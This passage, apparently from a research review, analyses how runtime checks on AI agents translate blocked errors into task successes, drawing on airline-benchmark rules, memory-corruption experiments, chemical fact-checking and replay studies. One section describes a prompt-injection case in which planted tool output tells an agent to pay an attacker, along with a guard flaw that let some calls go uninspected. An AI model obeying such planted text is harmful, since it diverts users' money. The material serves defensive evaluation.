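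### One rule at a time

Reddy and colleagues audited five of their rules, including one they had considered but left out of the main test. They checked the blocks, pooled from several sets of runs. They also removed one rule at a time from the set of five and measured the change in success.

| Rule | Blocks | True blocks | Precision | Change in success without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
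| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy restrictions (left out of the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The paper attributes almost all of the gain to the cancellation rule, because that rule made by far the most true blocks and was the only one whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, far less than expected if it accounted for almost all of a 12-point gain. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the removals, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the rules work as a set is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which rule produces the gain.

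Precision was a poor guide to these changes in success. All nine of the passenger rule's blocks were correct, yet success was higher without the rule. So few blocks could have little effect on the total either way.

### Where the rules fire

Fixed rules of this kind do nothing to a run unless they block something in it. Any real gain should therefore come from tasks in which a rule fires. Let *s* be the share of tasks in which the check blocks at least one call. The net effect is then an average over the two kinds of task:

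net effect = *s* × (effect in tasks with a block) + (1 − *s*) × (effect in the other tasks).

In the main airline test, the rules blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks. In those tasks, successful runs rose from 18 to 43 of 130, a gain of 19.2 percentage points. In the other 24 tasks, they rose from 56 to 62 of 120, a gain of 5.0 points. The formula gives 0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 12.4 points, which matches the measured gain across all 50 tasks.

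Reddy and colleagues omit the formula's last term, reasoning that a rule can only affect a run in which it fires. Without that term, the gain is 10.0 points. The confidence interval for the other 24 tasks runs from −5.0 to +14.2, so the rise on those tasks may well be due to chance.

The way the researchers sorted the tasks could also have contributed. They put a task in the group without blocks if the rules never fired during its five guarded runs. On some of these tasks, the agent may attempt a forbidden change only occasionally, and by chance made no attempt in those five runs. It could still have made such attempts in the unguarded runs and failed because of them. The comparison would then favour the guarded runs even though the check had done nothing. This would tend to make the 5.0 too high and the 19.2 too low, without affecting the total.

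The share *s* depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator chooses. On eight tasks chosen because they made this kind of violation likely, the gain was 30.0 points instead of 12.4. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues tested a simple check that a call refers to something that exists on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions, and it blocked nothing in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without the check and 51.0% with it, but the check can't have caused the difference because it never blocked a call.

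Reddy and colleagues ran eight tasks in the retail shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Successes fell from 40 of 64 runs without rules to 37 with them, a difference well within chance. They attribute most of the drop to a programming error that made the rules block corrected calls the shop's own tool would have accepted. A check that only repeats what the tools already enforce can't prevent any more errors, but it can still block valid calls.

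The result for gpt-5.2, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, is less certain. With the same four airline rules, its success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test with new runs. The gain did at least occur where expected, in the 18 tasks where a rule fired. Success there rose from 30 to 60 of 90 runs, while it fell by 2.5 points in the other 32 tasks. Success also fell in three of the 18 tasks, which Reddy and colleagues regard as real harm from the rules.

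### Effects per task, per firing run and per block

The gain of 12.4 points is an average over all runs of all tasks, including the many in which the rules did nothing. It is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many more requests will end correctly, but it doesn't describe what happens when a rule intervenes.

For gpt-4o-mini, the rules fired in 83 of the 250 guarded runs. If those runs produced all 25 of the extra successes in the 26 tasks with blocks, the effect was 25/83, or about 30 points per firing run. This is higher than the 19.2 points above because the 26 tasks also include 47 guarded runs in which no rule fired. The same calculation for gpt-5.2 gives 30 extra successes in 43 firing runs, or 70 points. Blocks would have had to turn at least seven in ten of those runs from failure to success, which is high enough to suggest that luck inflated the result.

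Dividing the same 25 extra successes by the 132 blocks gives an even smaller ratio, about one success for every five blocks. This ratio is hard to interpret because blocks in the same run depend on each other. In the airline task where the agent kept running into the same rule and never succeeded, each blocked retry lowered the average without making the rule any less useful in other tasks. A second block may also happen only because the first failed to change the agent's plan, so it makes little sense to credit them equally.

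A more direct way to measure the effect of a single intervention is to copy the agent at the moment it occurs. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sentry*, using a system that detects when an agent is stuck or reasoning without evidence and offers advice drawn from earlier recoveries. They took 200 such moments from four benchmarks. One copy of the agent received the advice and the other continued without it, and neither received any help after that. The copy with advice scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, and the remaining 101 pairs tied.

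The copies also show how many recoveries can be wrongly credited to a system. With advice, 60.5% of the agents got past the immediate problem, but 33.5% did so without it. Ji and colleagues separately report that Sentry resolved 81.7% of 939 detected failures, which includes simple corrections of invalid commands and has no comparison group. Some of those agents would have recovered on their own. The paired result is a fairer measure of one piece of advice, but it doesn't measure the effect per task, because a task may involve several interventions or none, and advice given at one point can change whether the agent needs more later.

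## Why can many blocked errors yield few extra successes, or the reverse?

A true block adds a success only if the error would have made the task fail and the agent then finishes the task correctly. Many errors are harmless, and many tasks fail even after the block, so a check can stop over a hundred errors but add only a few dozen successes. The opposite can happen when tasks share a memory, because one false record can make many later tasks fail, and blocking it at the start protects all of them.

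### From 200 blocks to 16 successes

The hypothetical operator again has 1,000 tasks and 200 blocks, this time with no repeated blocks. The check now inspects claims before the agent uses them, and 200 of the tasks receive a false claim. The check blocks 160 of these claims and misses 40. It also blocks 40 true claims in 40 other tasks. A later step, such as a booking tool that rejects unknown reservation numbers, would have stopped 40 of the 160 false claims anyway. The check therefore prevents 120 corruptions, each in a different task.

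Without the check, 50 of those 120 tasks would have succeeded despite the false claim and 70 would have failed. With the check, 30 of the 70 succeed, 25 still fail because the agent never gets the correct value, and 15 fail because of some other fault. The check also makes 14 tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In 4 of them it blocked a false claim that was harmless, and in the other 10 it blocked a true claim that the agent needed.

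| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| With a block | 200 |
| With a true block | 160 |
| With a prevented corruption | 120 |
| With a prevented corruption that would have caused failure | 70 |
| Recoveries | 30 |
| Recoveries minus disruptions | 16 |

The gain is 16 tasks in 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. The formula for the net effect gives the same answer. If 300 tasks fail without the check, *p* is 30%. The 30 recoveries are 10% of those failures, so *r* is 10%. The 14 disruptions are 2% of the 700 successes, so the net effect is 0.30 × 0.10 − 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.016. Only 70 of the 300 failures involve a corruption that the check prevents, so *r* would be 23% even if the agent recovered in all 70.

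Improving this check could raise or lower the number of blocks. Suppose it also caught the 40 false claims it now misses. Its blocks on the other 160 false claims produced 30 recoveries and 4 disruptions, so at the same rate, 40 more would add about 6.5 successes and bring the total to 240 blocks. If the check instead stopped blocking true claims, the operator would gain more successes, 10, with only 160 blocks.

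### Errors that agents repair or never use

The proportions in this example are invented, but there is good evidence that many errors do no lasting harm. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traced what became of the errors in 50 failed runs from two existing collections. Three computer science students read all 1,373 steps and marked any that contradicted the task, an earlier result or the agent's own reasoning. The 381 steps that all three marked were counted as errors, an average of 7.6 per run.

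One error in each run was already labeled the critical error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success if everything afterwards had gone right. The students sorted the other 331 errors by what happened next.

| What happened to the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 205 | 62% |
| No later step used it | 22 | 7% |
| A later step relied on it and it persisted to the end | 104 | 31% |

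In one example of an unused error, the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

A check that blocked each of the 381 errors once could have turned at most 50 failed runs into successes, or about one for every eight blocks. The ratio would be lower across all runs, because successful runs also contain errors, and blocking those errors adds no successes.

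The split between repaired, unused and persistent errors is somewhat uncertain because the students' agreement on it was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.378 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The paper also says that a label stood only if all three students chose it independently, yet all 331 errors have a label, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement. The broad finding is still plausible, since agents in *When to Intervene?* recovered without help from a similar share of their errors on computer tasks.

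Which error a check blocks can matter more than how many it blocks. Qi and colleagues describe a run in which an airline customer wants to change her flights and, if it costs no more than $200, upgrade to business class. The agent makes nine errors in 49 steps. It soon corrects five of them, including a false statement that travel insurance waives change fees. It also leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its sums, which wastes time but would not have ruined the task.

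At step 25, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight. The airline's policy forbids this because all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin. When the agent submits the change, the booking system prices both flights as business class, and the total of $725 is more than the customer's gift card holds. The agent takes this for a payment problem. It tries another gift card, a certificate that is too small, and a split payment that the tool doesn't support, then transfers the customer to a human.

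A check on payments could have correctly blocked several of these calls without saving the run. A check on the cabin rule would have needed to block only once, before the first attempt to pay. Qi and colleagues conclude that correcting the error at step 25 would also have prevented the main payment errors that followed. They inferred this from the run's record and did not rerun it with the error corrected.

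### Violations that happen to end well

An agent can also break a rule and still reach the right result. Suppose a customer says she booked her ticket this morning, and this time it is true. If the agent cancels the ticket without looking up the booking date, it skips a step the policy requires, but the database still ends up correct. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss and measure how often it happens.

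Six models each attempted a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, four times per task. For every call that changed the database, a program that tests the call against the policy had to read certain records. If the agent had not obtained the same information in any earlier step of the run, and the final database was still correct, the run counted as a near miss.

Near misses made up between 8.4% and 17.3% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. GPT5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 such runs. The models most often failed to confirm that a new flight was still open for booking. This part of the result depends on the researchers' version of the benchmark, because they added a tool for looking up a flight's status. However, they also accepted a flight search as a valid way to check.

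A check that requires an agent to follow a procedure, such as Reddy and colleagues' rule that the agent must read a record before changing it, would correctly block a call in each of these near misses by its own rule. But it couldn't add any successes, because these runs already succeed, and it might turn some of them into failures. A check that looks up the booking date itself would allow the cancellation, because the policy permits it. Two checks that enforce the same policy can therefore block very different numbers of calls while preventing the same wrong cancellations.

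The lookup is still worth requiring where customers may lie, because skipping the lookup then leads to a forbidden cancellation. Near misses measure that risk rather than the number of successes lost.

The measured rate of near misses also depends on the program that searches the runs. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly, and the researchers used it for the main results. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% of one model's runs and 20% of another's, and more than half of its flags were wrong.

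### Bit flips in processors

Hardware engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. A cosmic ray can flip a stored bit in a processor. Protection slows the processor and uses power and chip area, so designers need to know how many flips would do harm. The architectural vulnerability factor of a part of the processor is the probability that a flipped bit there will change the program's output.

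The factor is 0% for the branch predictor, which guesses which instructions come next, because a wrong guess only slows the program down. It is close to 100% for the program counter, which holds the position the program has reached. Most parts fall in between because they hold important bits at some moments and irrelevant ones at others. Engineers calculate the factor for these parts as the share of a part's bits that the program needs, averaged over time.

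In a simulation of a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, running standard test programs, the average factor was 28% for the queue of waiting instructions and 9% for the units that carry them out. These are upper limits, because the analysis treated every bit as important unless it could show otherwise. A storage cell in the queue was empty 30% of the time. Another 42% of the time, it held something that could not affect the output, such as a padding instruction, a calculation whose result was never used, or an instruction fetched after a wrong guess.

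A part's contribution to wrong outputs is its rate of bit flips multiplied by its vulnerability factor. If two parts have the same number of flips and their factors are 28% and 9%, protecting the first prevents about three times as many wrong outputs, even though either protection would correct the same number of flips.

Some protection can detect a flipped bit but not correct it, so the processor has to stop the program. Engineers call this a false detected error if the flip would have done no harm. Cells in that queue are occupied 70% of the time and hold irrelevant bits 42% of the time. If a detector stopped the program for every flip in an occupied cell, at least 60% of the stops would end a program that would otherwise have produced the right output.

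The 4 disruptions among the 50 tasks with harmless false claims are the same kind of loss. The example assumes that only 4 of these tasks fail, not all 50, because an agent, unlike a halted program, can continue after a block.

### Failures that remain after the block

In the example, 40 of the 70 tasks that needed rescuing fail even though the check blocked the false claim. In 25 of those 40, the agent lacks the correct value. If a customer needs a refund to a particular account and the check rejects a false account number, the refund still can't go out until someone provides the correct one.

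The other 15 tasks fail because of a second fault. The definition of a critical error excludes these cases because it assumes that the agent makes no mistakes after the correction, but real agents often do. The failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined contained about two persistent errors each besides the critical one. Some of these were consequences of the critical error and would have disappeared with it, but others would have remained.

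Qi and colleagues also tested how far an agent gets with much more help than a block gives. Their system diagnosed each failed run of an agent built on GLM-5.1. They then added the diagnosis to the agent's instructions and had it start the same task again.

| Tasks | Failure rate at first | After a second attempt with the diagnosis | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22.0% | 10.0% | 55% |
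| Retail | 15.8% | 4.4% | 72% |
| Coding | 28.0% | 19.0% | 32% |

On the coding tasks, two thirds of the failures remained even after a fresh start with a written account of what had gone wrong. Some of those accounts were probably mistaken. In a separate test, the system identified the exact critical step in 53% of failed airline and retail runs and in 24% of failed runs on a harder set of coding tasks.

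The rescued shares also overstate what the diagnosis contributed. The researchers repeated only failed tasks, so the success rate could not fall, and some tasks would have succeeded on a second try without any advice. An agent that only has one call rejected gets less information and must continue from a half-finished run. The example's assumption that 30 of 70 tasks recover is therefore not especially pessimistic.

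### One stored falsehood and many later tasks

If an agent keeps its notes for later use, a block can affect more than the task in which it occurs, because a false note can also cause failures in later tasks. In Kwon's example, a rumoured promotion became a record of administrator status, and any later request for access might rely on that record.

Suppose 20 later tasks read a false record from memory, and each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to fail as a result. The record then causes 20 × 0.10 = 2 extra failures on average, so a check that keeps it out of memory gains two successes with one block. In the 1,000-task example, 200 blocks gained 16 successes, or 0.08 per block, so this block gains 25 times as many as the average one there.

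The expected number of failures a stored falsehood causes is the sum of the increases in failure risk across all the tasks that read it. A falsehood that no task reads causes no failures, however serious it looks. If a falsehood raises each task's failure risk by 10 percentage points, blocking it gains more than one success on average once more than ten tasks would have read it. If the increase is 2 points, more than fifty tasks would have to read it.

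Preventing even a few corrupted records from entering shared memory can account for much of a check's value. If just 8 of the 120 corruptions prevented in the example would have entered shared memory and each caused two later tasks to fail, the check would save another 16 tasks, doubling its value with the same 200 blocks. A test that clears the agent's memory after every task would miss half of that benefit.

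### Errors that multiply

The calculation above assumes that the store holds one false record and that later tasks only read it. But agents may also write their answers back into the store, so a false answer becomes a new record for the next task to read. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied this loop with a store where nothing is ever deleted.

Their store started with ten records about one figure for a company. The researchers had invented both the company and the figure, so the right answer could not have been in the model's training data. A false record differed from a true one by a single digit. At each step, the agent received eight records, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store held 160 records.

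In one experiment, only one of the ten initial records was false. When the software picked the eight records at random, 53% of the runs ended with a store that was mostly false. In each of those runs, the agent must have given at least 79 wrong answers, which works out to an average of at least 40 per run across all runs. If a store of ten true records would have stayed mostly true, keeping out the one false record would have prevented most of these wrong answers.

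The result depends heavily on how the software selects records. Many memory systems rank records by how similar their text is to the question, rather than picking at random. With ranking, 0% to 3% of the runs ended mostly false. The ranking kept returning the same records, most of them true, so the false one had little chance to spread. When nine of the ten initial records were false, every run with ranking ended mostly false, compared with 93% under random selection.

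A third method removed duplicates, so the agent saw each distinct answer only once. When one record in ten was false at the start, 90% of runs with this method ended with mostly false records, probably because the true answer no longer outnumbered the false one in what the agent read. Blocking an error at the start may therefore add dozens of correct answers or almost none, depending on a part of the system unrelated to the check.

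The value of a block also varies greatly between runs of the same system. Chen and colleagues traced two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B that both started with nine in ten records false. In each, seven of the first eight records the agent read were false. One agent still answered correctly, then gave 148 correct answers out of 150 and ended with 7% of its stored records false. The other repeated the falsehood and never gave a correct answer. Of 220 runs from this starting point with five models, 173 ended with mostly false records and nearly all the others ended with a large majority of true ones, so an average over such runs describes hardly any of them.

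Models copy a falsehood less readily when they already know the truth. The researchers repeated the experiment with real capital cities. When all eight records gave a wrong capital, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the countries and regions they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. A check on memory should therefore matter most for facts that a model can't have learned in training, such as a customer's booking date.

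The timing of true records also matters. In another experiment, the store again began with nine false records in ten, and the researchers had the system write 15 guaranteed true records during each run. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when these came first, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule.

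Part of the reason is dilution. One new record makes up 9% of a store that previously held ten, but less than 1% of a store that held 150. The same applies to a false record, so blocking one probably helps more early on, when the store is small. Dilution doesn't explain everything, since most runs had settled on a direction within the first few steps, and Chen and colleagues found no mechanism that explains why.

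These experiments repeated one question 150 times, so they measure how an error spreads through the records on a single topic, not how many different later tasks it would cause to fail. They also exclude deletion and correction, which many real memory systems allow. The 40 wrong answers therefore indicate how large the effect of one block can become, but are not an estimate for a typical assistant.

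Chen and colleagues also tested a check that let a new answer into the store only if it agreed with the majority of the existing records. When the store started out mostly true, the check helped or made no difference. When it started out mostly false, the check rejected true answers and accepted false ones, and the store ended 99% false with every model. Each rejection of a true answer added one to the number of blocks but kept a correction out of the store.

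## How much comes from blocking, and how much from supplying the correct value?

To separate the effect of blocking from the effect of supplying the correct value, an experiment needs three conditions: no check, a check that only blocks, and a check that blocks and supplies the correct value. In the 1,000-task example, the agent completes 700 tasks without a check and 716 with one that only blocks. In 25 of the tasks that still fail, the agent never gets the correct value. Suppose the check now supplies it and all 25 succeed.

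| Condition | Successes | Gain over no check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 700 | |
| Block only | 716 | 16 |
| Block and correct value | 741 | 41 |

Blocking produces 16 of the 41 extra successes, and supplying the correct value produces the other 25. The 14 disruptions stay the same in this example, although in practice a supplied value could undo some of them or cause new ones.

A study that only compared "no check" with "block and correct value" would find the gain of 41 successes but couldn't show how much came from blocking and how much from the correct values. Blocking alone might lose 10 successes and the correct values add 51, or blocking might add all 41 and the values none. An operator with no source of correct values shouldn't install the check if blocking alone lowers success, and has no reason to pay for a source if blocking produces the whole gain.

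The 25 successes measure the gain from supplying the correct value when the check already blocks errors. Measuring the effect of the value alone would require a fourth condition, in which the agent receives the correct value but the check rejects nothing. If that condition also gained 41 successes, the blocks would be unnecessary.

Some checks give a reason for the refusal but not the correct value. Sankar and colleagues compared refusals with and without a reason. Agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call for 9.1% of blocked actions when given a reason, compared with 5.5% when not (p = 0.02). Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). One model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. This model solved 43 tasks only when refusals came without reasons, but in 35 of those tasks, the run with reasons contained no blocks, so the reasons can't have caused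 those 35 failures.

*SecureGARD* (2026) tests a system that, after blocking a call, lets the agent make a limited attempt to meet the missing precondition. Without this recovery step, GPT-4o-mini completed 8.3 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks and 9.8 points fewer tasks under attack, but the share of successful attacks stayed the same.

### Checking chemical facts against a database

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied a check that supplies correct values. They asked four models 528 questions about molecules and crystals, three times each. A program picks out claims in the answers, such as a molecule's formula, a crystal's symmetry group or a compound's formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements). It checks each claim against public databases or physical laws. If a claim fails, the model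 receives the database value and answers again.

Without the check, 22% of the models' formulas were wrong. With it, 4% were wrong, and the system needed 3.2 times fewer lookups than one that retrieves data for every question. The errors were concentrated in obscure substances. Without the check, the models made no errors on the best-known compounds, but 58% of their formulas for the most recent ones were wrong.

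The study has no condition in which the database check flags a claim but withholds the correct value, so the drop from 22% to 4% can't be divided directly. Polat and colleagues instead divide it into detection and repair, using five rates:

- *e₀* is the share of answers that are wrong without the check.
- *r_d* is the detection recall, the share of wrong answers that the check flags and sends back.
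- *r_p* is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that become right once the model has the reference value.
- *φ* is the share of right answers that the check flags.
- *ρ* is the share of flagged right answers that become wrong on the new attempt.

A wrong answer becomes right only if the check flags it and the model then repairs it, which has probability *r_d·r_p*. Wrong answers that stay wrong therefore make up *e₀*(1 − *r_d·r_p*) of all answers. A right answer becomes wrong only if the check flags it and the new attempt spoils it, which adds (1 − *e₀*)·*φ·ρ*. The error rate after the check, *e₁*, is the sum:

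*e₁* = *e₀*(1 − *r_d·r_p*) + (1 − *e₀*)·*φ·ρ*.

Subtracting *e₁* from *e₀* gives the reduction in errors, *e₀·r_d·r_p* − (1 − *e₀*)·*φ·ρ*. This is the net-effect formula applied to answers instead of tasks, with recovery rate *r* = *r_d·r_p* and disruption rate *d* = *φ·ρ*.

For formulas, *e₀* was 0.22, *r_d* was 0.82 and *r_p* was 0.97. If false flags do negligible damage, the predicted error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

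The match between the predicted and actual gains is partly luck. The supplementary data cover 444 formula answers that the researchers could grade both with and without the check. About 98 were wrong at first, and the rates predict that 78 of those would be corrected. The check corrected 86, 8 more than predicted, but 6 right answers became wrong, which the prediction leaves out. These two differences nearly cancel, so the net gain was 80.

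The difference is larger for formation energies. The check caught only 22 of about 115 wrong answers (19%), yet 45 wrong answers became right and 18 right answers became wrong. At least 23 of the corrections must therefore have come from something other than repairing a flagged error. The identity assumes that an answer changes only if the check flags it, but the two conditions were separate runs, and answers can vary between runs. Those 23 corrections roughly offset the 18 answers that became wrong, so the check may still account for most of the fall in the error rate from 31% to 24%.

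Polat and colleagues conclude that detection, not repair, limits this kind of check. Across the types of claim they tested, models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors when given the reference value. Detection recall varied far more, from 82% for formulas to 19% for formation energies.

### Detection without a correct value

To catch more errors in formation energies, the researchers added a second detector. It compared several sampled answers to the same question and flagged the answer if the samples disagreed too much. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose.

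The second detector supplied no reference value, so the model had to try again with the same knowledge that produced the error. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were right. In the identity, *r_p* is then the chance that the model finds the right answer unaided, and a high *r_d* helps little if that chance is low.

The detector also had poor precision. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong.

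The second detector is the closest the study comes to a block-only condition, but it differs from the database check both in which answers it flags and in what the model receives afterwards. A comparison that isolated the effect of blocking would keep the database check's flags and withhold its values.

The study shows that a second attempt alone is not enough. When the researchers asked models to criticise and revise the formation energies they had given, without outside data, the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. A more elaborate method, in which models wrote and answered questions to test their own claims, did not meaningfully change the error rate for formation energies and reduced the rate for formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

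In another condition, the researchers used no check, but put the correct value in every prompt and told the model to restate it. For formation energies, 1.0% of answers were then wrong or missing, compared with 33% under the database check. The check's weak point there was detecting errors, which this method doesn't need to do. The check's advantage was that it required 6.2 times fewer lookups.

The 1.0% is a best case because the supplied values came from the same records the researchers used for grading. When a program had to find the values itself, it succeeded for only 23 of 101 materials, and 33.9% of the values given as answers were wrong, no better than without help.

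For formulas, there is only weak evidence that the check works better than supplying the correct value in advance. When the prompt contained the correct formula but didn't tell the model to repeat it, 43% of answers counted as wrong or missing, against 25% with the check. But in 65% of the missing answers, the correct formula was in the text and the grading program failed to connect it to the compound.

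### When the reference is wrong

A supplied value can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Polat and colleagues found this risk with band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity. Their database held calculated band gaps, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than measured ones, but the models usually gave measured values. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors, and 107 of them were correct measured values.

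A check that only blocked these answers would waste time and might lead the model to change some of them. A check that supplied the calculated values would probably do more damage, because models readily adopt a reference value. In the identity, both *φ* and *ρ* would be high. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the apparent error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero, so none of those apparent errors had needed correcting.

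In a test on physical constants, an outdated reference caused the check to introduce errors. The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, answered every question correctly without the check, but the check replaced five of their correct answers with wrong ones. All five errors disappeared when the researchers updated the reference for one constant, whose value depends on the standard pressure.

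The first analysis of the constants showed a large gain from the check, from 84% correct to 99%. The researchers then found that the grading program had misread about 23 of the 29 apparent errors, often by dropping the exponent from a number in scientific notation. When the check flagged one of these answers, the model restated the same number in a form the program could read, which counted as a repair. With a better grading program, accuracy was 95.0% without the check and 95.7% with it.

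### Differences between models

Two of the four models accounted for almost all of the average improvement in formulas. The table gives each model's formula error rate and its net corrections, which are the number of wrong answers made right minus the number of right answers made wrong.

| Model | Wrong formulas, without → with the check | Net corrections, formulas | Net corrections, formation energies |
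|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% → 8% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 0% | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% → 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% → 1% | 58 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 made almost no formula errors to correct. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the check caught none of those 57 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 50% of its formulas wrong and didn't improve either, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the check couldn't read.

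The stronger models seemed to benefit on a subject where they made more errors. On isotope half-lives, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%. Polat and colleagues treat these gains as suggestive because neither is statistically significant after their strictest correction for the number of tests.

### From correct facts to correct answers

Polat and colleagues also measured downstream success on 52 tasks whose answers depend on facts the check can verify. In one type, the model has to calculate a compound's molar mass from its formula. Success was 83% without the check and 80% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.6).

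Wrong facts led to wrong final answers in 9% of the baseline runs, and the check fixed 28% of those answers, a gain of about 2.5 percentage points. It also turned 8% of the answers that had been right into wrong ones, a loss of about 6.6 points. Most flags concerned side remarks, and 203 of the 205 flags that the researchers audited had no bearing on the answer.

The researchers then extended the check to calculate the final quantity itself and give the model the result whenever the model's answer differed. Success rose to 90%, with 19 answers fixed and 5 broken compared with no check. Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%. Because this check does the last step of the task, the 7-point gain measures the program's ability to calculate the answer as much as the value of catching an error.

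### What agents do after a block

Agents don't always need the check to supply the correct value, because they may already have it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed agents guarded by AttriGuard, which tries to block tool calls caused by an attacker's instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a transfer to Alice, and an attacker plants text in a tool's output telling the agent to pay Mallory instead.

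The researchers ran 14 tasks five times each with planted text that conflicted with the user's request. The guard blocked 13 calls that the user hadn't authorised, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked 9 authorised calls, and the user lost the authorised result each time.

This contrast likely arises because the agent still had the user's request after a block. When the guard refused a payment to Mallory, the agent could return to the request and pay Alice. When the guard instead refused a payment to Alice, the agent had no other correct action to take. The chemistry models often didn't know the correct formula, and the question didn't contain it.

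The 12 recoveries and 9 losses nearly cancel out. Over all 70 runs, the authorised result occurred 38 times without the guard and 47 times with it, but the confidence interval for the difference is −11.4 to +38.6 percentage points. The evidence that the guard stopped harm is stronger, because the attacker's chosen outcome fell from 17 runs to 2. The rates of 12 in 13 and 9 in 9 come from few blocks on only 14 tasks, so they could be quite different elsewhere.

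A fault in the tested version of AttriGuard also complicates the result. After some blocks, the guard failed to inspect the agent's next batch of calls. Across all guarded runs, 18 of 168 sensitive calls went through uninspected for this reason. Fifteen of these had an authorised effect and two carried out the attacker's instruction. Some agents may therefore have recovered only because the guard did not inspect their next call.

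### Replaying runs with one step repaired

Another way to measure the value of a repair is to restart a finished run from the step that contains an error. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, did this with multi-agent systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the runs for local errors that did not seem to decide the outcome. The researchers then continued each run from the error in two ways. A no-op replay kept the original step, to measure how often the outcome changes by chance. A repaired replay replaced the step with a corrected version, also written by Gemini.

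The tests covered seven combinations of system and benchmark, each with 50 failed and 50 successful runs. The table shows how many runs succeeded after a no-op replay and after a repaired replay.

| System and tasks | Failed runs, no-op → repaired | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Successful runs, no-op → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% → 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% → 91.7% |
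| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% → 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% → 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% → 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% → 78.0% |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% → 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% → 90.5% |
| MagenticOne, assistant tasks | 2.7% → 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% → 40.4% |
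| MrlX, web research | 9.5% → 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% → 39.2% |

In school maths, 49.4% of the failed runs succeed after repair, but 42.1% succeed when replayed with nothing changed. Without these no-op replays, we would seriously overstate the benefit of repair.

For MetaGPT, repair raises success among previously failed runs by 46.2 points but lowers it among previously successful runs by 6.3 points. By the formula for the net effect, repairs like these would raise overall success only if more than 6.3/(46.2 + 6.3), or 12%, of runs fail without them.

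Repair helped most on exam questions and olympiad problems and had no clear effect on long assistant or research tasks. One possible reason is that the researchers gave Gemini the question when they asked it to correct a step. They told it to fix only the identified error, but a corrected step on a multiple-choice question may already contain the answer, which a single step in a long web search rarely does. Some of the 46.2 points may therefore reflect Gemini's ability to answer exam questions rather than the value of removing an error.

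MASIF also has no block-only condition, in which the faulty step is removed and the original agent tries again by itself. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to one in replays run to motivate a new training method. Its agent, Qwen3-8B, failed 111 of 140 household tasks in ALFWorld. In 72 of the failed runs, the agent made a pivotal mistake, meaning an action that lengthens the shortest remaining route to the goal or makes the goal unreachable.

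The simulation includes an oracle, a program that has access to the complete state of the house and can calculate the best next action. He and colleagues replayed each of the 72 runs from its first pivotal mistake, four to eight times under each condition.

| Change to the run | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% (3.8 to 13.0) |
| Agent chooses again at the pivotal step | 6.9% (2.4 to 12.2) |
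| Oracle chooses one later action | 17.2% (8.3 to 27.5) |
| Oracle chooses the action at the pivotal step | 59.0% (48.3 to 69.8) |
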